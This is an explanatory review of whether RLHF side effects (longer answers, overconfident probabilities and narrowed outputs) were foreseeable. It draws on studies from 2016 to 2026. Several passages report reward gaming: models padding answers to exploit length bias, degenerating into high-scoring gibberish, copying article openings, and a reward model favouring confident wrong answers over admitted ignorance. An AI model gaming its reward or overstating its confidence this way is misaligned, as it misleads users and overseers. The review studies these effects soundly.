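If the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution, the effect on the average has a simple form. Write μ for the starting mean, s for the standard deviation and b for the reward per extra token:

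new mean = μ + s² · b/β

If the starting model's answers have a mean length of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, the new mean is 100 + 1,600 × 0.1 = 260 tokens. The standard deviation stays at 40, so the new mean is four standard deviations above the old one. Only about one in 30,000 of the starting model's answers was at least that long.

| How often raters choose the answer that is 100 tokens longer | Average length after training |
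|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 52% | 126 |
| 55% | 164 |
| 62% | 260 |

The calculation assumes that the score keeps rising with length, which can't be true forever, and that training reaches the optimum, which it usually doesn't. But the shift isn't implausibly large. Moving the average from 100 to 260 tokens produces a KL divergence of 8 from the starting model, less than the 14 and 18 reached by the two final policies of Stiennon and colleagues.

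The formula also shows why the 2020 study was a poor guide to what would happen in chat. The shift is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, and the summaries varied little in length. If summary lengths are spread evenly between 24 and 48 tokens, their standard deviation is about seven tokens, and the same bias and the same β would lengthen the average output by about five tokens. With a standard deviation of 40 the growth is 160 tokens, and with 80 it would be 640, if raters' preference held up over such large differences in length.

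Anyone could have done this arithmetic in 2021, since Stiennon and colleagues had published the objective. But they would not have known how widely the starting model's chat answers varied in length, or whether raters would still prefer the longer answer at 300 or 500 tokens. If raters had started to prefer shorter answers at 150 tokens, answers would have stopped growing at that length.

### How much of the reward gain is length?

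The most thorough study of this question came out after all three candidate cut-offs, so it can't show foresight, but it does show how large the effect can be. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models, an openly available family from Meta, with reinforcement learning on three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT comparisons, in which people chose between two long answers to a question.
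- Technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred.
- RLCD, a set of conversations with no human judgments at all. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under a prompt that asked for something unhelpful, and the other reply counted as preferred.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training had improved the answers in other ways, a 110-token answer from the trained model should score higher than one of the same length from the starting model. They averaged these differences and divided by the total gain in reward to get the share of the gain that a change in length can't explain.

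| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything else. That figure is less precise than it looks, because few of the starting model's answers were as long as the trained model's, which left few answers of similar length to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a model trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, whose answers averaged 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, so length still explained most of it. Length explained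 less of the gain on Stack Exchange, partly because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

In the first two rows, the bias grows before reinforcement learning begins. Always choosing the longer answer in the WebGPT data would have matched the human choice only 55.7% of the time, about the same as in the 2020 study. But the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

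To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward model was about each training pair. Its confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, so it had learned little about why people preferred one answer to the other. In most of the few pairs where its confidence was high, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. Length is easier to detect than quality, so a reward model that fails to judge quality can still lower its loss a little by favoring longer answers.

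### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model and rewarded length directly. The score was highest at a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset, and fell steadily on either side. It contained no information about accuracy, relevance or style. Simulated judges then compared the results with answers from the starting model:

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
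|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On all three datasets, a reward that ignored quality did about as well as one learned from preferences.

The judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warned that these may be biased towards length too. But if the judges had merely counted tokens, the last row should look better. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and didn't beat the starting model, while the model trained with the length-only reward beat it with an average of 118 tokens. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from the length-only training, its advantage shrank on all three datasets and almost disappeared on RLCD. They guess that the penalty rules out easy ways of filling space, such as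 repetition, so the model has to add description to write longer answers. If so, some of the improvement that people credit to learned human preferences may come from training a model to write more while keeping its output close to normal text.

They also tried to stop answers from getting longer. During reinforcement learning, they strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalised length, and left overlong answers out of training. These measures usually made answers shorter than ordinary RLHF did, but never as short as the starting model's, and they always lowered the reward. Penalising length and leaving out long answers each failed on two of the three datasets, because the reward stopped increasing during training.

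No intervention worked on every dataset, but changing the reward model's data worked better on one of them. The researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this reduced average length to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred the result to ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed, at 0.62.

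One of their smaller experiments suggests that verbosity doesn't follow from optimisation alone. They kept the optimiser the same and changed only the preferences, training a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its scores had a *negative* correlation with length, of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Reinforcement learning against that reward model didn't make answers longer.

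### Are longer answers simply better?

Longer answers are better up to a point, which is the best objection to treating length growth as a side effect. A longer summary can cover more facts. In the 2020 study, the human-feedback models improved most on coverage, which labelers counted as part of quality.

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether length explained one of their results. On news articles, their labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary, even though copying the opening is a crude way to summarize. The copied sentences were about 50% longer than the reference summaries. The researchers reread 20 comparisons in which the copied sentences had won by a wide margin and found the labelers' reasons sound. Of the reference summaries, 13 had left out a key point and 10 had added information that wasn't in the article. When the researchers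 estimated how the copied sentences would have scored at the reference summaries' length, they still came out slightly ahead.

An example from Singhal and colleagues shows how training can improve an answer while also adding a lot of text that the user probably doesn't need. Asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the starting model answered only "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then spent most of a paragraph explaining why a magnet couldn't separate glass, cups, or sand and salt.

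This makes any correction for length debatable. The regression in the 2020 study removes the whole advantage associated with length, including any part due to useful extra content, so 65% may understate how much better the models had become. The 20-token groups in the 2023 study have the same problem. If adding a relevant fact improves an answer and lengthens it from 100 tokens to 130, the method attributes the improvement to length. Neither study's number measures verbosity in the strict sense of extra length at equal quality.

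But the objection can't explain everything. It doesn't easily explain the results for the edited summaries, which people had shortened to improve them. Other people mostly agreed that the edited versions were better, but the reward model scored them higher less often. It also doesn't easily explain why answers on Stack Exchange became both shorter and more popular with the simulated judges once the training data was balanced. Some of the added length was useful and some was padding, and the reward models' scores didn't reliably distinguish the two.

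### The effect and its size

Researchers had already observed the growth in length by the earliest of the three cut-offs. In 2020 OpenAI reported that labelers and the reward model both favoured longer outputs, and that the trained models wrote longer ones as a result. From then on, anyone who expected developers to apply the same method to chat could also have worked out that chat models would give longer answers. Accounts that say people discovered verbosity after ChatGPT's release are wrong.

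However, nobody seems to have published a forecast before January 2022 that chat assistants would write twice as much as the models they started from, or that users would find this tiresome. If anything, the 2020 result suggested that the effect would be small. It came from a task with a tight length limit, and correcting for length lowered the models' 70% by only five percentage points. Researchers who read it closely had good reason to control for length in their evaluations, but less reason to expect a rambling product. Even in 2023, Singhal and colleagues wrote that length mattered "much more than previously thought".

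## Was the loss of calibration predicted, or only measured?

The best-known evidence of calibration loss is two plots in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI took the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, grouped options with similar probabilities, and plotted the share of each group that was correct. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007. After post-training, the fine-tuning that ends in RLHF, the ECE was 0.074.

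Researchers at Anthropic reported the loss of calibration in one of their own models in July 2022 and called it "not surprising". *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits the first observation to the GPT-4 report, which came out eight months later.

### What sharpening does to a multiple-choice answer

In OpenAI's plot of the post-trained model, probabilities between 60% and 90% were further off than those between 10% and 40%. This is roughly what one would expect if training exaggerated the preferences that the base model already had. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% to four options. Sharpening raises each probability to some power above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a power of 2.5, it gives:

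| Option | Base model, and how often the option is right | After sharpening | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 26 points too high |
| B | 30% | 21% | 9 points too low |
| C | 10% | 1% | 9 points too low |
| D | 10% | 1% | 9 points too low |

The largest error is at the top because A gains probability from all three other answers. The model would still choose A, so its exam score wouldn't change.

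The example also shows why ECE values from different papers are hard to compare. Checking only the model's most probable answer gives an error of 26 points, while averaging over all four options gives 13. OpenAI plotted all four options, but many researchers compute ECE from the most probable answer alone.

### Anthropic's measurement in July 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They found them well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial test. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

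Calibration also depended on the format of the question. The question had to list the options with letters before the model chose one. Otherwise a single answer could split its probability among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. So a base model can be well calibrated in one format and less so in another, and a poor result after fine-tuning could come partly from a format that no longer suits the model.

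Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they called "a quick experiment" on an assistant they had trained from these base models with Anthropic's RLHF procedure. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. They attributed this to reinforcement learning, which "tends to collapse language model predictions towards behaviors that receive the most reward". Setting the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely repaired calibration on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature couldn't repair.

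### Is "not surprising" a prediction?

The researchers called the loss of calibration unsurprising, but this report doesn't count that as a prediction. They said it in the same sentence that reported the result, and people who already know an outcome often call it unsurprising. They also cited no earlier forecast.

The reason they gave can still be judged separately from their claim not to be surprised. If probability concentrates on the most rewarded answers, the assistant should be overconfident, so an underconfident assistant would have counted against the explanation. The explanation was also in print before the measurement.

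In April 2022 Bai and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the July paper, wrote that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions". They also found that the gender biases of their large RLHF models closely resembled those of a base model running at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature of a calibrated model makes it overconfident, so a reader who believed that base models were calibrated could have inferred the July result from that comparison. Kadavath and colleagues made the connection in the July paper, noting that their repair matched the finding on gender bias.

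Bai and colleagues included a section on calibration in the April paper, but it doesn't supply the missing prediction because it concerns the preference model, their name for the reward model. They compared the probabilities implied by its scores with people's actual choices. A preference model trained only on judgments of helpfulness was very well calibrated, and one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly underconfident.

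They welcomed this because it meant a rise in reward would reliably predict how often people would prefer the new model, at least for answers like those in the training data. But the reward model's calibration doesn't show whether the policy's own probabilities match how often it is right, and even a perfectly calibrated reward model can produce an overconfident policy.

### Why the objective favours overconfidence

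A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading probabilities that gives forecasters the best average grade when they state the true probability. Log loss, which developers use in pretraining, is one. The theory is much older than RLHF, and the usual reference is a 2007 paper by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery.

Expected reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the earlier example, where "tea" is right 70% of the time and a right answer earns one point, a model that says "tea" with probability q earns 0.3 + 0.4q on average. This rises in a straight line up to q = 1, so the reward gives the model no reason to stop at 0.7. Log loss gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer made with certainty, but under this reward a wrong answer earns nothing however sure the model was.

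The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that pulls the policy back toward the model it started from, and developers sometimes made it very weak. Bai and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

A more realistic reward leads to the same place. Suppose 70% of raters prefer "tea" to "coffee", and the starting model also gives "tea" a probability of 0.70. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly can score each answer at the logarithm of its original probability, because σ(log 0.7 − log 0.3) is exactly 0.7. Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

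optimal π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( log π₀(y)/β ) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1 + 1/β. If β is 2/3, the power is 2.5. Then 0.7^2.5 is 0.410 and 0.3^2.5 is 0.049, and after rescaling, the policy outputs "tea" with a probability of 0.89.

In the example, the starting model was calibrated, the raters preferred each answer as often as it was right, and the reward model matched their preferences exactly. The policy is still overconfident by 19 points because the same information enters twice, first through the starting model and again through the reward. A β below 1 then gives the reward extra weight.

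| Starting probability of the likelier of two answers | After training (β = 2/3) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 13 points |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 19 points |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 17 points |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 10 points |

The table gives the direction of the change, toward overconfidence, and requires of raters only that they prefer right answers to wrong ones. We can't use it to predict how overconfident a particular assistant will be, because real raters don't vote in exact proportion to the truth and real training stops short of the optimum.

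### What a single temperature can and can't repair

Setting the temperature to T divides every log-probability by T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If training has raised the probabilities to the power 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 undoes the change exactly. In the example, 0.410^0.4 is 0.70 and 0.049^0.4 is 0.30. The method was already standard, since Guo and colleagues had proposed it for neural networks in general in 2017.

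Adjusting the temperature also never changes which answer the model ranks first, so a developer loses no accuracy by doing it on multiple-choice questions. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that Anthropic's training had sharpened the model's probabilities about equally on all three and had left much of the base model's information about uncertainty intact.

A single temperature can't restore calibration when training sharpens some subjects more than others. Suppose training raises probabilities to the power 2.5 on history questions and to the power 5 on medical ones. An answer that started at 0.70 ends up at 0.89 in history and 0.986 in medicine. A temperature of 2.5 brings the history answer back to 0.70, but it brings the medical answer down only to 0.84. A higher temperature would correct the medical answer but leave the model underconfident in history.

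Adjusting the temperature also fails to restore calibration when training changes how the model ranks the answers. If raters share a popular misconception, the policy may learn to favour an answer that is right only 30% of the time. With two options, no temperature can push the leading answer's probability below 50%, so the model stays overconfident.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 base model with Llama 2-Chat, the version fine-tuned with RLHF. The chat model's answers depended more on how a question was worded. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings, and testing it on several paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. When a model favours different answers to two phrasings of the same question, adjusting the temperature can lower its confidence in both answers but can't remove the inconsistency.

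Anthropic's test was also a favourable case because the answer to a lettered question is a single token, so adjusting the temperature for that token adjusts the probabilities of whole answers. A paragraph has many tokens, and flattening the probabilities for each token in turn isn't the same as flattening the probabilities of whole paragraphs.

Xiao and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found temperature scaling to be the most effective calibration method, but they also cite a 2019 analysis suggesting that it may work less well than people first believed. OpenAI's two ECE values for GPT-4 don't show whether the model's loss of calibration came from even or uneven sharpening, since either can produce an ECE of 0.074.

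### Is it a fault at all?

Someone who asks a yes-or-no question of a model that is 80% sure of "yes" probably wants to hear "yes" every time, rather than "no" on every fifth attempt. A base model's probability for the word "yes" is an estimate of what comes next in a text, but after reinforcement learning it is the probability that the assistant gives that answer, and a good assistant should nearly always give its best answer. On this view, the GPT-4 plots show only that these probabilities are no longer a convenient measure of the model's uncertainty, and what matters is whether the assistant can still report that uncertainty when asked.

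The argument is right about what users want from a one-word answer, and it explains why nobody designing the reward would have noticed a problem. But the loss still does harm. Token probabilities take no extra work to read, and a developer could have used them to decide when to warn a user or hand a question to a person. After RLHF, the developer first has to recalibrate them on questions with known answers, which most chatbot users can't do.

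Confidence stated in words did turn out to be partly separate from the model's own probabilities. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to state their confidence in answers to trivia, science and misconception questions. The stated percentages were typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Asking for several possible answers before the percentage improved calibration further.

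So these models still had usable information about their uncertainty, but the probabilities of their answers reflected it poorly. That doesn't show that preference training left stated confidence unharmed. Testing that requires comparing the same model's statements before and after RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) makes that comparison and also tries changes to the reward meant to curb overconfident statements. It came out long after all three cut-offs.

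### What raters would have to reward

For stated confidence, the direction of the effect isn't fixed by the general form of the objective. A developer can write a reward that makes honesty pay. One example is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a version of the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average rewards are:

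| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning with this reward would teach a model to say 70%. Raters who compare two answers don't apply such a formula. "Certainly" looks better than "probably" when an answer turns out to be right, and to offset that, raters would have to mark "certainly" down by a large and fairly precise amount when the answer turns out to be wrong. Whether they do depends on the raters, so this case resembles verbosity.

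Bai and colleagues had a little evidence on this question in April 2022. They tested their preference model on pairs of answers that people had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In three cases, the model confidently ranked a polished but misleading answer above a better one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how American presidential elections work, it scored a detailed answer with several errors far above one that said "I don't know" and suggested Google.

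The evidence is suggestive at most. People wrote the misleading answers on purpose, while the preference model had been trained only on answers written by models, so it may have done poorly just because these answers were unlike its training data. The researchers didn't expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest, but they also found that RLHF improved their large models' scores on TruthfulQA. A reader in April 2022 could have taken the paper as a hint that RLHF would discourage models from admitting doubt, or as a sign that it made them more truthful.

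Automatic tests can create the same incentive without any raters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". So a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero.

When researchers put a proper scoring rule into the training objective, calibration improved. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (2024) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with such a rule, applied to the predictions that readers make after reading a long answer. The model was better calibrated than strong models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and just as accurate. The improvement carried over to writing biographies, which the training hadn't covered. This supports the diagnosis that the choice of objective caused the loss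 of calibration.

### Did the damage happen before reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's plots compare only the base model with the finished one, so they can't show which stage of post-training reduced calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the stages separately and found that reinforcement learning didn't cause the loss.

They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA base model using two datasets of instructions with answers. Alpaca has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples, and OpenAssistant has about 11,000 English pairs that volunteers wrote. The researchers used equal-sized samples of the two for a fair comparison. They then measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

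Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm generally grew with each of the three passes through the data. OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU, calibration improved after the first pass with OpenAssistant and then deteriorated. Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca did more harm because its answers are much more alike, though they admit that this is mostly intuition.

They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, and found that further passes usually raised the ECE by only about 0.001. They then trained a reward model on answers that GPT-4 had ranked and used it to run reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-tuned model. Its calibration did not get significantly worse, even after three passes. They called this surprising, which suggests that by 2023 researchers had come to expect RLHF to harm calibration.

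The harm from fine-tuning is consistent with the argument from scoring rules, even though supervised fine-tuning usually uses log loss, just as pretraining does. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities only for the data it scores. A model trained three times on the same small set of similar answers becomes confident in them, and that confidence can extend to exam questions the data never covered.

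The finding about RLHF is less certain than the one about fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA for the reinforcement learning to save computation, and their own earlier experiments had shown that LoRA protects calibration, so LoRA may explain why the effect was small. The model had also lost calibration before this stage, and a weak or short run of reinforcement learning would have little effect anyway.

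Anthropic's result is stronger evidence against blaming supervised fine-tuning for all of the calibration loss. Apart from a step that Bai and colleagues compared to simple prompting, all of their fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, and Kadavath and colleagues trained their assistant in exactly the same way. Supervised fine-tuning can hardly explain why that assistant was miscalibrated. Most likely, either stage can harm calibration, depending on the data and how hard the developer trains, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 combine the effects of both in unknown proportions.

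### Calibration restored after training

Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse, in which a model chooses the preferred answer over the rejected one more often than people do. In the tea example, 70% of raters prefer "tea", but the trained policy says it 89% of the time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

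To restore calibration, they fine-tuned the preference-trained models with log loss on questions and answers from a particular field. They also tested a variant that added a penalty on calibration error. The two methods reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, depending on the model and the method of preference training.

They also asked whether a model has to give up accuracy to become calibrated. In their theory, the threshold is the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. If that were 60%, for example, a model below 60% could in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above 60% couldn't be perfectly calibrated and would face a trade-off. They found that models are typically below the threshold after preference training, and cross it only when a developer fine-tunes them further for accuracy. If that's right, these models didn't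 have to become overconfident to get more answers right. However, the threshold depends on the current state of the technology, and nobody can observe it directly.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives similar evidence from models whose training had ended with another form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning afterwards gave an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which slightly narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make the confidence more informative.

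Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration in these repairs but harmed it in the study by Zhu and colleagues. They trained on Alpaca, which has general instructions with model-written answers, while the repairs used correct answers to the kinds of question on which the researchers then tested calibration. Log loss restores calibrated probabilities on whatever kind of data it is applied to, so it can help or hurt depending on how well the training data match the test questions.

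### The verdict at each cut-off date

Calibration loss was already predictable when InstructGPT appeared in January 2022. The theory of scoring rules dated from 2007, OpenAI had published the objective in 2020, and earlier work had found that reinforcement learning narrows what a text model writes. From these, a developer could have worked out that an assistant's probabilities would become too extreme, without assuming any fault in the raters.

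The weakest premise was that the base model was well calibrated to begin with. Kadavath and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that researchers had typically needed to adjust language models' predictions to calibrate them on questions. The encouraging exception was a brief test on MMLU in the 2021 paper on Gopher, DeepMind's large language model. So in January 2022 it was easier to derive that RLHF would sharpen the probabilities than to see that this would damage good calibration. An explicit forecast from before that date would raise the grade to a specific prediction, but the Anthropic researchers who called the effect unsurprising didn't cite one.

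Four months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported a loss of calibration in an assistant trained with RLHF. They also reported the direction of the effect, a cause and a partial remedy. Because they published after InstructGPT's release, their report does not count under the stricter cut-off.

The same earlier observation predates OpenAI's March 2023 plots for GPT-4 by eight months. The plots confirmed and quantified the loss of calibration in a much more widely used model.

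These verdicts cover the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, not the confidence it states in words. Theory did not predict which way preference training would shift stated confidence without a further assumption about raters. The closest thing to evidence before ChatGPT was a preference model that scored "I don't know" poorly in three test cases.

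## Who warned that maximising reward would narrow the outputs?

Published warnings about the loss of variety go back further than those about the other two side effects. By November 2016, researchers who trained music generators with reinforcement learning had raised this concern in print, and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective is partly a response to it. The researchers who used the penalty expected it to work.

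### A penalty meant to keep variety

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues wanted to improve a neural network that wrote melodies one note at a time. The network had learned from existing music, but its tunes wandered and sometimes repeated a note too often. The researchers could base a reward on rules of music theory, but they didn't think any known reward fully captured what makes a tune beautiful.

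Earlier work had used ordinary training on data only as a starting point and then let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues objected that this "does not encourage diversity of the generated samples" and can cause problems when the reward is incomplete. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for moving away from it:

maximise E[ r ]/c − KL(π ‖ p)

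Here p is the original network, π is the new one, and a larger c gives the reward less weight. Multiplying everything by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β.

The penalty protects variety because of what the KL divergence contains. Subtracting it from the reward is the same as adding two terms:

−KL(π ‖ p) = E[ log p ] + entropy of π

The first term rewards outputs that the original network considers likely, and the second rewards variety. Suppose three melodies have equal rewards, and the original network writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The best policy under the first term alone always writes the first melody, because it is the most likely, while the best policy under both terms keeps the original percentages. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version with only the first term and noted that it learns a deterministic policy, which isn't ideal for generating sequences.

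They reported that their method produced varied melodies, which people found significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

In July 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They had recorded people's conversations with more than 40 dialogue models and derived rewards from signs that a conversation was going well, such as positive sentiment or a long chat. This is closely related to RLHF because the models learned from human reactions, although nobody compared pairs of answers.

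They added the penalty mainly because a model that learns only from recorded conversations tends to overrate replies it has no data about, and the penalty keeps it near replies it does have data about. They also valued the entropy term for keeping replies varied, because dialogue systems are "known to collapse to an uninteresting, small number of repeated samples". They cited earlier research for this, so the problem was already familiar in 2019. But they were describing dialogue systems in general and didn't attribute the collapse to the reward.

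### Sharper translation models

The same month, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) measured how much reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English translation model to score well on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, and used no KL penalty. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

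They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad. BLEU rose to 30.72, almost the same result as before. They suspected that some of the improvement came from the sharpening itself, which they called the peakiness effect.

It may seem odd that a reward containing no information could sharpen a model. The explanation lies in how the algorithm samples. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and either choice earns one point. The algorithm raises the probability of whichever token it happens to sample:

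- Nine times out of ten it samples the likelier token, whose probability rises a little.
- One time in ten it samples the other token, and the likelier token's log-odds fall by nine times as much as they would have risen.

The average change in the log-odds is zero. But a translation model rarely samples from the same context more than a few times during training, so in most contexts only the small increases occur. Choshen and colleagues simulated one such step on 10,000 next-token distributions from a trained model, and average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

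Another simulation used an informative reward. The best token earned two points, the tokens that started out in the top ten earned one, and all others earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the model was practically deterministic. It often settled on the wrong token, because training made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place.

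Choshen and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that their results were relevant to other kinds of text generation, because these also have a huge number of possible outputs with most of the probability on a few. In effect, they predicted two and a half years before InstructGPT's release that reinforcement learning would narrow the outputs of text generators in general.

In June 2021, Kiegeland and Kreutzer disputed the claim that sharpening might explain the improvement, in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They adapted a translation model to a kind of text it hadn't trained on. BLEU rewards raised its score by up to 6.7 points, depending on the training method. A constant reward sharpened the model more than any other setting they tried but didn't improve its score.

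However, Kiegeland and Kreutzer confirmed that reinforcement learning concentrates probability, as Choshen and colleagues had found, though they disagreed about whether this was why translations got better. On familiar text, training with BLEU rewards raised the average probability of the most likely token by about 25%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 during training reduced this increase to 17%, with about the same gain in BLEU. A constant reward raised the probability by only 1%, so most of the narrowing on familiar text seems to have come from the BLEU rewards.

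### Gibberish without the penalty

OpenAI adopted the KL penalty in its first experiments with human comparisons of text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They credited the penalty to both papers by Jaques and her colleagues. They wrote that they used it because it acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model is reliable and, in the story tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic.

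They also showed what happens without it. For this test, they replaced human judges with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which rewarded positive sentiment. The researchers printed two continuations for each of three unrelated story openings. All six were the same string of nonsense, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

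Next, they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats, the entropy of about ten trillion equally likely continuations. The continuations now varied but were still gibberish, and phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" recurred often. The average score was still about 8.

The two terms of the KL penalty explain this result. The first rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability, which keeps the output readable. An entropy bonus is only the second term, which rewards variety of any sort, and there are far more ways to vary nonsense than sensible prose. The experiment also shows why high entropy doesn't prove that a model has kept the kind of variety people want.

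Ziegler and colleagues also published the formula for the optimal policy that Korbak and colleagues later interpreted as a Bayesian update. They used it to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Their policies were well short of this optimum after a training run of the usual length, but longer training closed most of the gap. So by 2019, OpenAI researchers had both the formula and evidence that training moves a policy towards this optimum.

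### Narrowing that the penalty didn't stop

The summarisation models in the same paper became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". The team trained them with the KL penalty, setting β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

| Share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words | |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.6% |
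| Human-written summaries | 5.1% |

Copying was a safe strategy. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. Labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues treated the copying as a problem with the labels and didn't describe it as a loss of diversity. The models varied which sentences they copied, but settling on one way of writing summaries is still a form of mode collapse, and it happened despite the penalty. Starting from a model that had learned from human-written summaries reduced the copying considerably.

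A clearer case came from a bug. A coding change reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training rewarded negative sentiment while keeping the output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the story opened innocently. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They presented this as a lesson about bugs, but it is also a first-hand report, from 2019, of a model's outputs narrowing to one subject while remaining readable.

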